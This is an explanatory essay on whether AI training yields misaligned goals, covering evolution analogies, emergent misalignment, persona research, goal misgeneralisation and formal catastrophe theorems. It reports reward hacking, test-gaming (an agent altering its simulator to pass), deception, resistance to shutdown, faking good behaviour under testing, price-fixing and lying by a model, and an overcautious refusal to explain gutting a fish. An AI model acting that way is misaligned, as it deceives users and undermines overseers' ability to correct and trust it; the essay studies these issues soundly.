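The developers of a language model write a training procedure, rather than specifying line by line what the model should do, as a traditional programmer would. The model is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections are set by billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During pre-training, the model predicts the next word of a document, and a method called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. During post-training, they adjust the weights further to make the model's replies more helpful and less harmful. Nobody writes a goal into the weights at either stage. In the online *Resources for Chapter 2* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares sum this up as "grown, not crafted".

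According to Yudkowsky and Soares, training produces whatever scores well and is easy for gradient descent to find. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's online supplement, compares the result to a squirrel's urge to bury nuts. A squirrel could in principle understand that winter is coming and that it will need food to survive and breed. But its ancestors had to get through winter long before any of them had a brain that could make such a plan, so natural selection favoured those with a bare urge to hoard. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI systems with similar urges, because an urge that happens to produce good replies is easier to find than a real grasp of what the developers want.

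Yudkowsky and Soares think flattery is already an example. Developers have often reinforced replies that flattered the user. A model that wanted to help people and a model that wanted people to say it had helped would give the same answer in most conversations, so the training data do not separate the two. They say that current models have ended up closer to the second, with bad results for users on the edge of psychosis.

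In another entry in the supplement, on why an AI might end up with aims its training was not meant to produce, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, and most likely it would have a jumble of such preferences. All of them produce a red barn during training. They would lead to different behaviour if the system became much cleverer or gained the power to change its surroundings, because it could then find better ways to get what it wanted than painting barns. They conclude that a superintelligence would pursue something that seemed pointless to us, and that our extinction would be a side effect.

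### The comparison with evolution

Their main evidence that this happens is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on a single measure, how well they passed on their genes. They evolved to like sweet food because it was usually nutritious in their surroundings, and well-fed people had more children. Their descendants then invented junk food, which tastes good but harms health, and contraception, which lets people have sex without reproducing. Sperm banks offer men the chance to have hundreds of offspring with very little effort, yet few men donate.

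Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll about a superbeing that offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into a million children. By the standard of natural selection, this is worth as much as having tens of thousands of children of your own. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents turned it down. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since they had described the superbeing as "shady" and the respondents included many of Yudkowsky's followers. Still, it shows that human desires only loosely match reproductive success, even though natural selection shaped them.

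Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks we can learn roughly nothing about machine learning from the comparison, because natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Natural selection changes the genome, which determines how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's knowledge and values then form in the brain over a single lifetime, and the next generation has to learn them afresh. Gradient descent changes the weights, where a model stores what it has learned. The genome is therefore most like the developers' training code, and the pattern of connections in one person's brain is most like the weights.

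If Pope is right, contraception is a poor example of a trained mind going astray in new conditions, because the brains of people alive today learned from modern surroundings. Prehistoric and modern people are like two separately trained systems, which Pope expects to differ more than one system does when it moves between two settings. Human history would then exaggerate how far an AI is likely to drift after training.

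He explains the love of ice cream in the same way. Someone eats it, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person goes looking for more. He concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, partly because developers often use reward systems that are themselves trained, and nobody knows exactly what those systems reward. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar case with moneylending. You do get what you train for, in the sense that a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to charge interest will very probably come to think so too.

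Joe Carlsmith points to another difference. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection could not make them desire it. A language model encounters the concepts of honesty and helpfulness in pre-training, before its developers begin to shape its conduct. It could still understand both perfectly and care about neither, like the well-read paperclip maximiser. But the squirrel story depends on the real target being far harder for the mind to represent than the shortcut, and a model that has read much of what has ever been published does not have that difficulty.

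*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the website LessWrong, offers breeding as a closer analogy for AI training than natural selection. Dog breeders wanted animals that were gentle with people and largely got them, because they could look at each litter and choose which dogs to breed. But they could select only for behavior they saw, so a dog clever enough to behave well whenever the breeder was watching would have been selected too.

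Evolution proves that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. But it is a single case, and it differs from AI training at the step in dispute, so it cannot justify the near-certainty of the book's title. Flattery by AI systems is better evidence because it comes from gradient descent. It also suggests a less exotic danger than strange goals with no apparent source, since developers rewarded systems for winning approval and got systems that behave as if they wanted it.

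### Counting goals

The red barn example follows a more general pattern of reasoning, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Only a tiny fraction of the goals a superintelligence could have are compatible with human survival. Without good reason to think that training favours those goals, we should expect a superintelligence to have others. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way when they write that most goals that would lead an AI to play a friendly role would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard.

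Nora Belrose and Pope replied to a version of this argument, discussed by Carlsmith, about systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. They applied the same reasoning to a case where the result is known. Researchers had trained a neural network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ways of assigning a sum to every pair, a number about 430 million digits long. The researchers used only 992 pairs for training. The number of rules that get all 992 right is still about 430 million digits long, and almost all of those rules give nonsense for the other pairs. By the counting argument, the network should have learned nonsense, but it learned to add well enough to solve problems it had never seen.

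Networks can also learn the useless rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set, and produced some that were almost perfect in training and no better than a coin toss elsewhere. These lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent on new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent itself strongly favours some rules over others, and that counting the possible rules doesn't reveal which. In their view, the mistake is to treat all outcomes as equally likely, which is true of dice because people make them that way.

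Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. He says there seem to be many ways for a system to end up with bad motives and still score well in training, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope answer that a generation of researchers was wrong when it had the same hunch about neural networks learning nonsense.

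The addition example shows that "most" does not imply "probably". It is less reassuring about goals, because addition has one correct rule and the test problems looked just like the training problems. An AI trained on human approval could learn at least two natural rules, helping people or pleasing them, and both fit its training data. Gradient descent may well favor simple, sensible rules without favoring the one the developers intended. The remaining worry is that the AI will learn one of a handful of plausible goals close to the intended one, rather than a goal drawn at random from all possible goals.

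### A small region of mind space

Pope also disputes the map that shows human minds as a tiny circle in a huge space of possible minds. He says the minds engineers can actually build occupy a very small part of that space, and that human minds are in the same part. The brain and the language model both learn mainly by predicting what comes next, and to a lesser extent from reward. The researchers who developed this method for AI kept what worked, and mostly weren't trying to copy the brain. The available training data is also narrow, and most of it is text that people have put on the web. In the piece where he makes this argument, Pope puts the chance of doom at about 5 per cent.

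Shared methods and shared data are more likely to give an AI human-like concepts than human-like concern for others. Tyrants have human brains and learn from other people, yet show little such concern. The human share of the training is also shrinking in one respect, since developers now also train models on problems that a computer sets and marks. Human writing would have less influence on a system that spent most of its training this way.

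Barnett and his co-authors, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly look at how existing AI systems behave. They found that the chapter making the main case for misalignment contains a fictional dialogue between two aliens and some 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but effectively no research on real models. The online supplement has more. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six kinds of incident, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler, and presents them as what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is "distinctly human". In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier says much the same about the Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's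 marriage, since jealousy is not an alien motive.

The critics are more convincing here, though they omit the stranger examples on the same page. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention conversations between two chatbots that turn into gibberish, and bad prose by one model that other models consider delightful. In one case, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. No human does these things, and they are good evidence of alien behaviour and perhaps of alien thinking, but protecting other players is an ordinary goal.

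A more serious charge is that no behaviour could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it was friendly. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* they discount even Claude's resistance to being made harmful, since many imperfect stand-ins for harmlessness would produce it too. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because we know a good deal about what motivates coworkers, while the motives of AI are the point in dispute.

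Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. He thinks many pessimists count only the bad behaviour. Collier adds that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected alien values from AI that programmers would write by hand, and that he now expects them because nobody writes AI that way. A conclusion may still be right when the original reasons for it no longer apply, but its defenders should then explain what would change their minds.

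### The model and the character it plays

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a more detailed account of why chatbots seem so human. It argues that a language model resembles an author more than a person. Suppose the model has to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To predict the next sentence well, it must keep track of what each character knows and wants. Pre-training on billions of such passages teaches the model to simulate a huge number of characters, real and invented. Post-training then refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant, and users talk to that character.

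On this account, a training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Gradient descent makes the Assistant more like a character who would have given the reply in that example. The theory lets people reason about a chatbot much as they would about a child or a person in a novel, and it suggests that if the Assistant becomes dangerous, the cause will be something like ambition or resentment.

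Claude sometimes writes as if it were human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A version of Claude in charge of a vending-machine business promised to deliver a customer's goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude's private reasoning, with some words about hiding a secret goal, and Claude filled in the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training taught it this. Claude learned it from stories about AI, so a model can pick up even the textbook example of an alien goal from human writing.

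There is also evidence from models' internal activity. Lu and colleagues found a pattern that tracks how strongly a model is behaving as an assistant. Weakening it makes the model seem to lose track of being an AI. The same pattern is present before post-training, when it is associated with helpful, professional human characters, so post-training appears to select among characters the model has already learned. Tice and colleagues found that the characters in the pre-training text also matter. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI produced better-behaved assistants, while adding descriptions of malign AI produced worse-behaved ones.

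Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*. They compare the model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She may become superb at playing any of them, but she will not get drunk, and her predictions would suffer if she did. They say that a model that learns to produce a kind person's words has likewise learned to predict kindness, and that whatever does the predicting is not very human-like at all.

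Marks and colleagues agree that the model and the Assistant are different things, but disagree about whether the model has goals of its own. An actress has wishes apart from her role, so one can ask what she will do when the play is over, but a model might have none. At one extreme of the possibilities they describe, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own inscrutable ends. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant without wanting anything. Between these is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to present. If developers trained a system to keep users talking, the router might learn to switch characters whenever a user grew bored. The system as a whole would then pursue attention, even though none of its characters cared about it.

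Marks and colleagues say they do not know which picture is right, and one of their experiments is hard to explain if the model merely predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether the Assistant would solve a probability problem, which it likes, or write a program for poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. Continuing the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads", which led to the probability problem, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Over many variants of the test, the model before post-training gave each side about even odds. Something learned in post-training was affecting the text even when the Assistant was not speaking. It may be a preference of the model itself, or the Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes.

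Training by reward can also create goal-directed behaviour with no human character in it. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random weights, without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could do something similar to language models, though they noticed no such change in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They work for a company that would benefit if its product were as easy to understand as a character in a story, but they have described the main weakness of their theory more clearly than most of its critics have.

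### Models that turn villainous

The persona selection model's most striking prediction is about emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley's team gave already aligned models a little further training, known as fine-tuning, on programming answers that contained security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also became toxic in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of the open model Qwen. Some answers expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world.

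Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons that help to explain the result. The effect did not appear when they fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code that had clearly been requested for teaching. The flawed code was therefore not enough to corrupt a model, and the effect depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious or reckless, but someone who writes them for a security class is being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

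*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later replication in which the open model Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then took the pattern of activity that represented honesty in the original model and strengthened it in the corrupted one. The honesty score rose to between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the method, higher than before the fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell by roughly half. The corrupted model therefore still had the original's concept of honesty but had become less inclined to act on it.

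Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity that they could turn up or down to make the misbehaviour worse or better. In ordinary pre-training documents, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuning seems to have activated a villainous persona that the model had learned from its training text.

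The villain and its professed ambitions are thoroughly human. Its goals are still alien in one sense, because they give no weight to human welfare, but the same is true of a human tyrant's goals. This weakens the hope that training on human data would make AI kind, since human writing contains many villains. It also weakens the view that a misaligned AI would want something nobody could have guessed.

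Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that no human changes character as easily as these models do. A programmer whose employer made him write sloppy code for a month would not start praising the Nazis. They count the result as mildly good news, because it suggests that training a model to be good in one respect may make it better in others. But they doubt that a model's idea of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to act on. One older model, for example, refused on ethical grounds to explain how best to gut a fish. They also think that if one light adjustment makes a model profess virtue and another makes it profess vice, neither drives its behavior, and that the machinery selecting the character matters more than the character it presents.

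In later studies, the effect looks more natural and harder to detect. According to the research survey in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), emergent misalignment can also follow from reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to capture. This has happened in the kind of training that companies use for their products. Soligo and colleagues argue that models become broadly bad because this is easier to learn through gradient descent than being bad in one narrow area. Dubiński and colleagues tested several remedies, including mixing in harmless data and rewording the training requests to make the bad behaviour acceptable. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training, so a developer who saw good test results could easily believe that the misalignment was gone.

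### Reading a model's internal workings

Researchers can read some of a model's internal workings, which one might not expect if its goals were alien. A tool called a sparse autoencoder separates a model's activity into features like the toxic persona, and Carlsmith notes that the results of such work often make sense to people. Templeton and colleagues, whose study Marks and colleagues cite, found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. Each feature is strongly active when the model reads text in which people show the trait, and the Assistant showed the trait too when the researchers strengthened the feature.

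Post-training seems to leave most of this vocabulary in place. A sparse autoencoder built for a model before post-training usually still works on it afterwards. In the setting Minder and colleagues studied, less than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions.

These results weaken the case that models think in ways people could never follow. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a system could combine familiar concepts into a plan that nobody would want. Marks and colleagues also warn that the patterns a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to read than those it develops later, in which case researchers would find mostly human concepts even if stranger ones were present. Readable features help mainly by making it more likely that someone will notice a bad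 plan before the system carries it out.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

Carlsmith, who wrote his reply to the book in 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts more of the pessimists' description than the other critics do. He thinks that people who fully understood how current systems make decisions might well find their motives strange, and he expects more powerful systems to be at least as strange. Some of the reasoning that models wrote out in tests by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research struck him as creepy. But he knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. When models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they were mostly trying to finish a task or protect some recognisable aim such as harmlessness.

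Carlsmith's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what follows if the motives are alien. He thinks this depends on the role the system is given. If a system had goals for the distant future and enough power to push the whole world towards them, those goals would have to be almost exactly right. An alien drive would be disastrous, but an ordinary human failing might be too. Yudkowsky calls a system that people could safely trust in this position a "sovereign". Carlsmith agrees that present methods cannot produce one, and he does not want anyone to try.

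Carlsmith would aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive their users, resist correction or seize power. The motives this requires are about actions more than outcomes. An honest person turns down a profitable lie without calculating its long-term effects, and an AI could have a similar aversion for reasons that no human shares. Carlsmith compares such an AI to software that recognises cats in photographs. The software does not process images as people do, and someone who knows its quirks can fool it with a picture that would not fool a person. It is still reliable enough for everyday use, including on photographs unlike those it learned from. An AI's refusals would likewise have to hold only in the dangerous situations it met.

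Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is better to aim for a system that accepts correction than for a sovereign, but they expect the attempt to fail. Carlsmith concedes that a system with even a few long-term goals might respond to a plan its scruples forbade by looking for the most similar one they did not quite rule out. He also concedes that it might fake good behaviour during testing. The stranger its motives were, the harder it would be for people to predict how they would apply in new situations, where human-likeness would help most.

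Commercial demand also pushes developers towards the kind of system in which alien drives would be most dangerous. Customers pay for agents that pursue a result over weeks or months, and the more a developer rewards results, the closer the product comes to such a system. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with its competitors and lied to get better terms, all for profit, a very familiar human motive.

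Carlsmith hopes that AI systems of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as reliably as present ones do, and that people can use them to work out how to make their successors safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with alien drives to turn down chances to take power. If developers ever find themselves doing so, he thinks they should prioritize stopping as soon as they can.

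## Whether a slightly wrong goal is enough for catastrophe

No known training method gives a machine exactly the goals its developers had in mind, so it matters how small an error could still cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think a very small one could. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their online supplement, they imagine engineers who load almost every human value into a superintelligence and leave out only the preference for novelty. The machine would steer towards a stagnant future in which the same "best" day repeated forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers with that much skill could almost surely keep the machine from escaping their control too early.

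People routinely tolerate imperfect goals in each other. A surgeon can care too much about her reputation and still operate safely. The third premise of the argument therefore requires that a machine's goals differ from ours in a way that leads to disaster, not just that they differ.

### Two ways for a goal to go wrong

An objective is misspecified when the measure that developers reward differs from the result they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini retell some well-known cases in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. One team wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the program flipped the red brick over instead. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course, and it circled a small lagoon hitting the same targets instead of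 finishing the race. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who was tired of his Roomba vacuum cleaner bumping into the furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, and it started driving backwards.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described in 2019 what a similar mistake might do in a far more capable system (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). In his example, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the machine has read the entire biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The request did not forbid giving people cancer, a condition nobody would think of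 mentioning to a human researcher.

A goal can also go wrong when developers reward exactly the right thing. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works well in training but differs from the intended one in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration. The researchers trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests, which required keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen,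 which represented keys it already had.

The agent had come to treat a means as an end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that this happens easily, because rewarding an agent for reaching a goal also rewards the reliable ways of reaching it. They find this worrying because power is a reliable way of reaching many goals.

More varied training helps, though not always. Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and the agents learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese usually was. Some learned this even when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the keys and chests. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake usually behaves much like one that values only chests. With ten keys and three chests, it makes long detours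 that reveal its mistaken goal. The proposed remedy is to concentrate training on situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This works only if the training includes situations that would expose the mistake.

All of these programs were simple, and their mistakes did no harm. They show that programs often end up with slightly wrong goals, but not what a machine would do with such a goal if it were much better than people at achieving it.

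### What would count as a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to answer this question mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They start by comparing random actions with random goals. A robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would do everything in its power to achieve it, and the result might look nothing like the world we know.

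They call the value of the useless but harmless case the contemporary value, since it leaves the world roughly as it was before anyone used the AI. The primordial value is the value of the world after a capable agent has pursued an arbitrary goal, and they expect it to be close to zero. The safety threshold lies somewhere between the two, and they count any performance below it as catastrophic. The argument isn't about malicious machines, which could do much worse than the primordial value.

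The same researchers proposed a finer scale in November 2026. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the world without the agent, whose value they call the baseline value, with a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, whose value they call the orthogonal value. An outcome is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value),

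where V is the agent's expected performance and η runs from 0 to 1. In one of their toy examples the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of what there was to lose. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the world worse but hardly moves along this scale.

Their more vivid example is Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A player spends a long time building a city and then brings in an AI to help. If the AI leaves a random jumble of blocks, the city is gone, which is a full catastrophe but still far better than the worst case. For a player with a phobia of spiders, the worst case might be a city where every building is a giant spider, which only an agent trying to upset the player would build.

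### How much a designer would have to specify

In the March paper, the true reward function scores every possible outcome from −1 to 1 by how much the designer would like it. An outcome is a whole future history, which for a coding agent would include every request it receives and every log it reads. No designer can write such a function down, so the agent works from a proxy reward, an approximation that might come from computer code, human ratings or a written list of principles. The agent knows its environment and picks whichever plan has the highest expected proxy reward.

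Both functions are consequentialist: they score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Developers could instead score the actions themselves, as they do when they train a system to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues think the promise of superintelligence depends on scoring outcomes, because a designer can then reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

The argument also depends on a measure of what the agent can do. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about. The designer doesn't know in advance what the environment will allow, so they average this probability over all the environments the agent might face. The attainability of any one complete history is usually tiny, because so many details have to come out right.

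Their first theorem sets a minimum on how much a safe proxy must tell the agent about the designer's preferences. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In simplified symbols,

I(R; P) ≥ (1/a) × D(T ‖ B).

Here I(R; P) is the number of bits that the proxy P carries about the true reward R, and *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. *T* is the safety threshold. *B* is slightly above the primordial value: it is the average true reward when the agent optimises the best goal that carries no information about the designer's wishes, plus half a standard deviation. D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

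D(T ‖ B) = T log<sub>2</sub>(T/B) + (1 − T) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and *B* is 0.001. The first term is half of log<sub>2</sub>(500), or about 4.48, and the second is about −0.50, so D comes to 3.98 bits. That is almost nothing. A designer could convey it by answering four questions. But the theorem divides this figure by the attainability:

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information in a safe proxy |
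|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,000 bits (500 bytes) |
| 1 in a million | about 4 million bits (half a megabyte) |
| 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits (500 terabytes) |

Half a megabyte is roughly the text of a novel, which a determined designer could supply. At six bytes a word, 500 terabytes is more than 80 trillion words.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the numbers multiply. Suppose all outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which group that is, so the proxy has to cover all of them. For the agent's average performance to reach 0.5, the outcome that the proxy ranks highest within a group has to be good about half the time, instead of one time in a thousand. That takes about four bits per group, or about four million bits in total.

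If the proxy carries less information than this, the agent's average performance must fall below the threshold. The average covers everything the designer is unsure of beforehand. With a threshold of 0.5, a project with a 40 per cent chance of a perfect outcome (worth 1) and a 60 per cent chance of ruin (worth 0) would average 0.4 and count as catastrophic, even though it might turn out well.

### Where the large numbers come from

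The theorem's strength comes almost entirely from attainability. If *B* were a millionth instead of a thousandth, D would rise only from about 4 bits to 9. Reducing attainability by the same factor would make the requirement a thousand times larger.

Low attainability matters this much only because the theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that the designer hates a future in which everyone has five tumours then gives no information about a future in which everyone has four. Human preferences are far from independent, so one short sentence can rule out an astronomical number of futures. An example is "Do not give anyone cancer", which takes 200 bits to store as plain text.

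Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem, and their second theorem deals with one simple form of generalisation. It groups outcomes into cells, with every outcome in a cell having the same value. The agent can therefore generalise perfectly within a cell, but it learns nothing about any other cell. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. An agent can usually reach some outcome in a large cell more easily than one particular outcome, so the minimum tends to fall.

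They doubt that it falls far enough to help. If the environment is deterministic, and all the outcomes in a cell are equally attainable, then a cell is exactly as hard to reach as any single outcome in it, and the enormous multiplier remains. These assumptions are hard to accept for broad categories, because together they mean that the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none. Among the futures in which the electricity grid runs normally and nobody dies, for example, some are out of reach, perhaps because they need weather that never comes, but a superintelligence could presumably bring about others. If it could reach a cell like that half the time, the minimum would drop to eight bits.

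Eight bits would not guarantee that the proxy is safe, because the theorem gives only the minimum information needed, and people may care about distinctions too fine for broad cells to capture. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller account of generalisation to later work. The proof is strong for an agent that can't extend what people tell it to new cases, but much weaker for one that can, and language models are fairly good at this.

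Their example of an electricity company doesn't depend on independence, and I find nothing far-fetched in it.

A coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid, and its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

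### Why a weaker agent may do better

In this model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. A coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone black out a region. Marklund and colleagues ask what happens if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises. Their third theorem considers an agent that seeks a higher proxy reward but is penalised for straying from its default behaviour. A number called the optimisation pressure sets the relative weight of the reward and the penalty.

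However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy can be specified within that limit, and at some level of pressure an agent pursuing it does better than its default. This result, called Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the default policies are sometimes better than others. A crude goal can improve matters if the agent pursues it gently, even if the same goal would be ruinous for an agent with no limits.

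Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pre-trained version during post-training, or stop training early. But the theorem proves only that a good level of pressure exists. The proof relies on a very small push away from the default, so the guaranteed gain may also be very small, and a developer can't use it to find the point where more pressure becomes harmful. Limiting an agent also limits what it can be used for, which is a serious drawback.

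The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the goal once, before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that asked questions and kept revising its idea of what people wanted might need far less information at the start. Marklund and colleagues add that today's systems usually have fixed weights when people use them and are not explicitly maximising any reward. Such systems might still behave as if they were maximising one, and Marklund and colleagues do not establish when they would be safe.

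### From imperfect to catastrophic

The philosopher Thorstad readily believes that developers will release misaligned systems, but he argues that this shows little. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and nobody would worry about it.

Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough for catastrophe. In catastrophic underweighting, a system gives far less weight than it should to the harm of some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, a system values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. Defenders of the argument need to show that training is likely to produce errors this large. Thorstad finds no existing case of goal misgeneralisation with an error close to this size, and notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

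He is right that the extra step needs an argument. But a single oversight could result in catastrophic underweighting if nothing else in the system made up for it, because a condition left out of a goal has no weight at all. Russell's cancer researcher has an excellent goal with one condition missing. The proxy for the power grid is likewise sensible in nearly every respect, yet it gives the agent no reason to leave the safety limits alone.

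Thorstad thinks that when a stated goal fails to rule out a harmful strategy, something else in a modern system usually would. Such oversights are easy to imagine when programmers have to write goals as simple formulas, but a superintelligence need not understand what people mean so crudely. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests in a game, because the game gives no points for keys.

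### Goals in plain language

In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had already based a more general argument on the same ability. Their argument was about language agents, in which a program repeatedly calls a large language model and stores the agent's goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, a group of these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing his neighbours, and by the evening everyone was discussing his chances.

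People can tell such an agent to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense, instead of inventing a formula about the height of a brick. An agent told to open chests, and that keys are useful for opening them, would collect only as many keys as it needed. People could also read the agent's plans, and a weaker AI could check them for signs of danger.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explored how language agents might change an estimate by Carlsmith, which implied about a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from misalignment if people developed AI of roughly human generality. The figure fell to 1.9 per cent or 0.05 per cent, depending on how strongly they assumed language agents would reduce the individual risks. They offer these numbers only as illustrations. Kirk-Giannini later stressed that the claim concerns loss of control, not deliberate misuse of AI.

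They raise several doubts about their own argument. The underlying language model might develop its own goals and secretly serve them when it writes an agent's plan, such as one for a Valentine's Day party. They think this is unlikely, because the model would not know that its answers were steering an agent and could not hide a plan in a memory that people can read. They worry more about truly unfamiliar situations. An agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, might discover an intelligent form of life that the mining was harming and keep mining. They add that a human might do the same.

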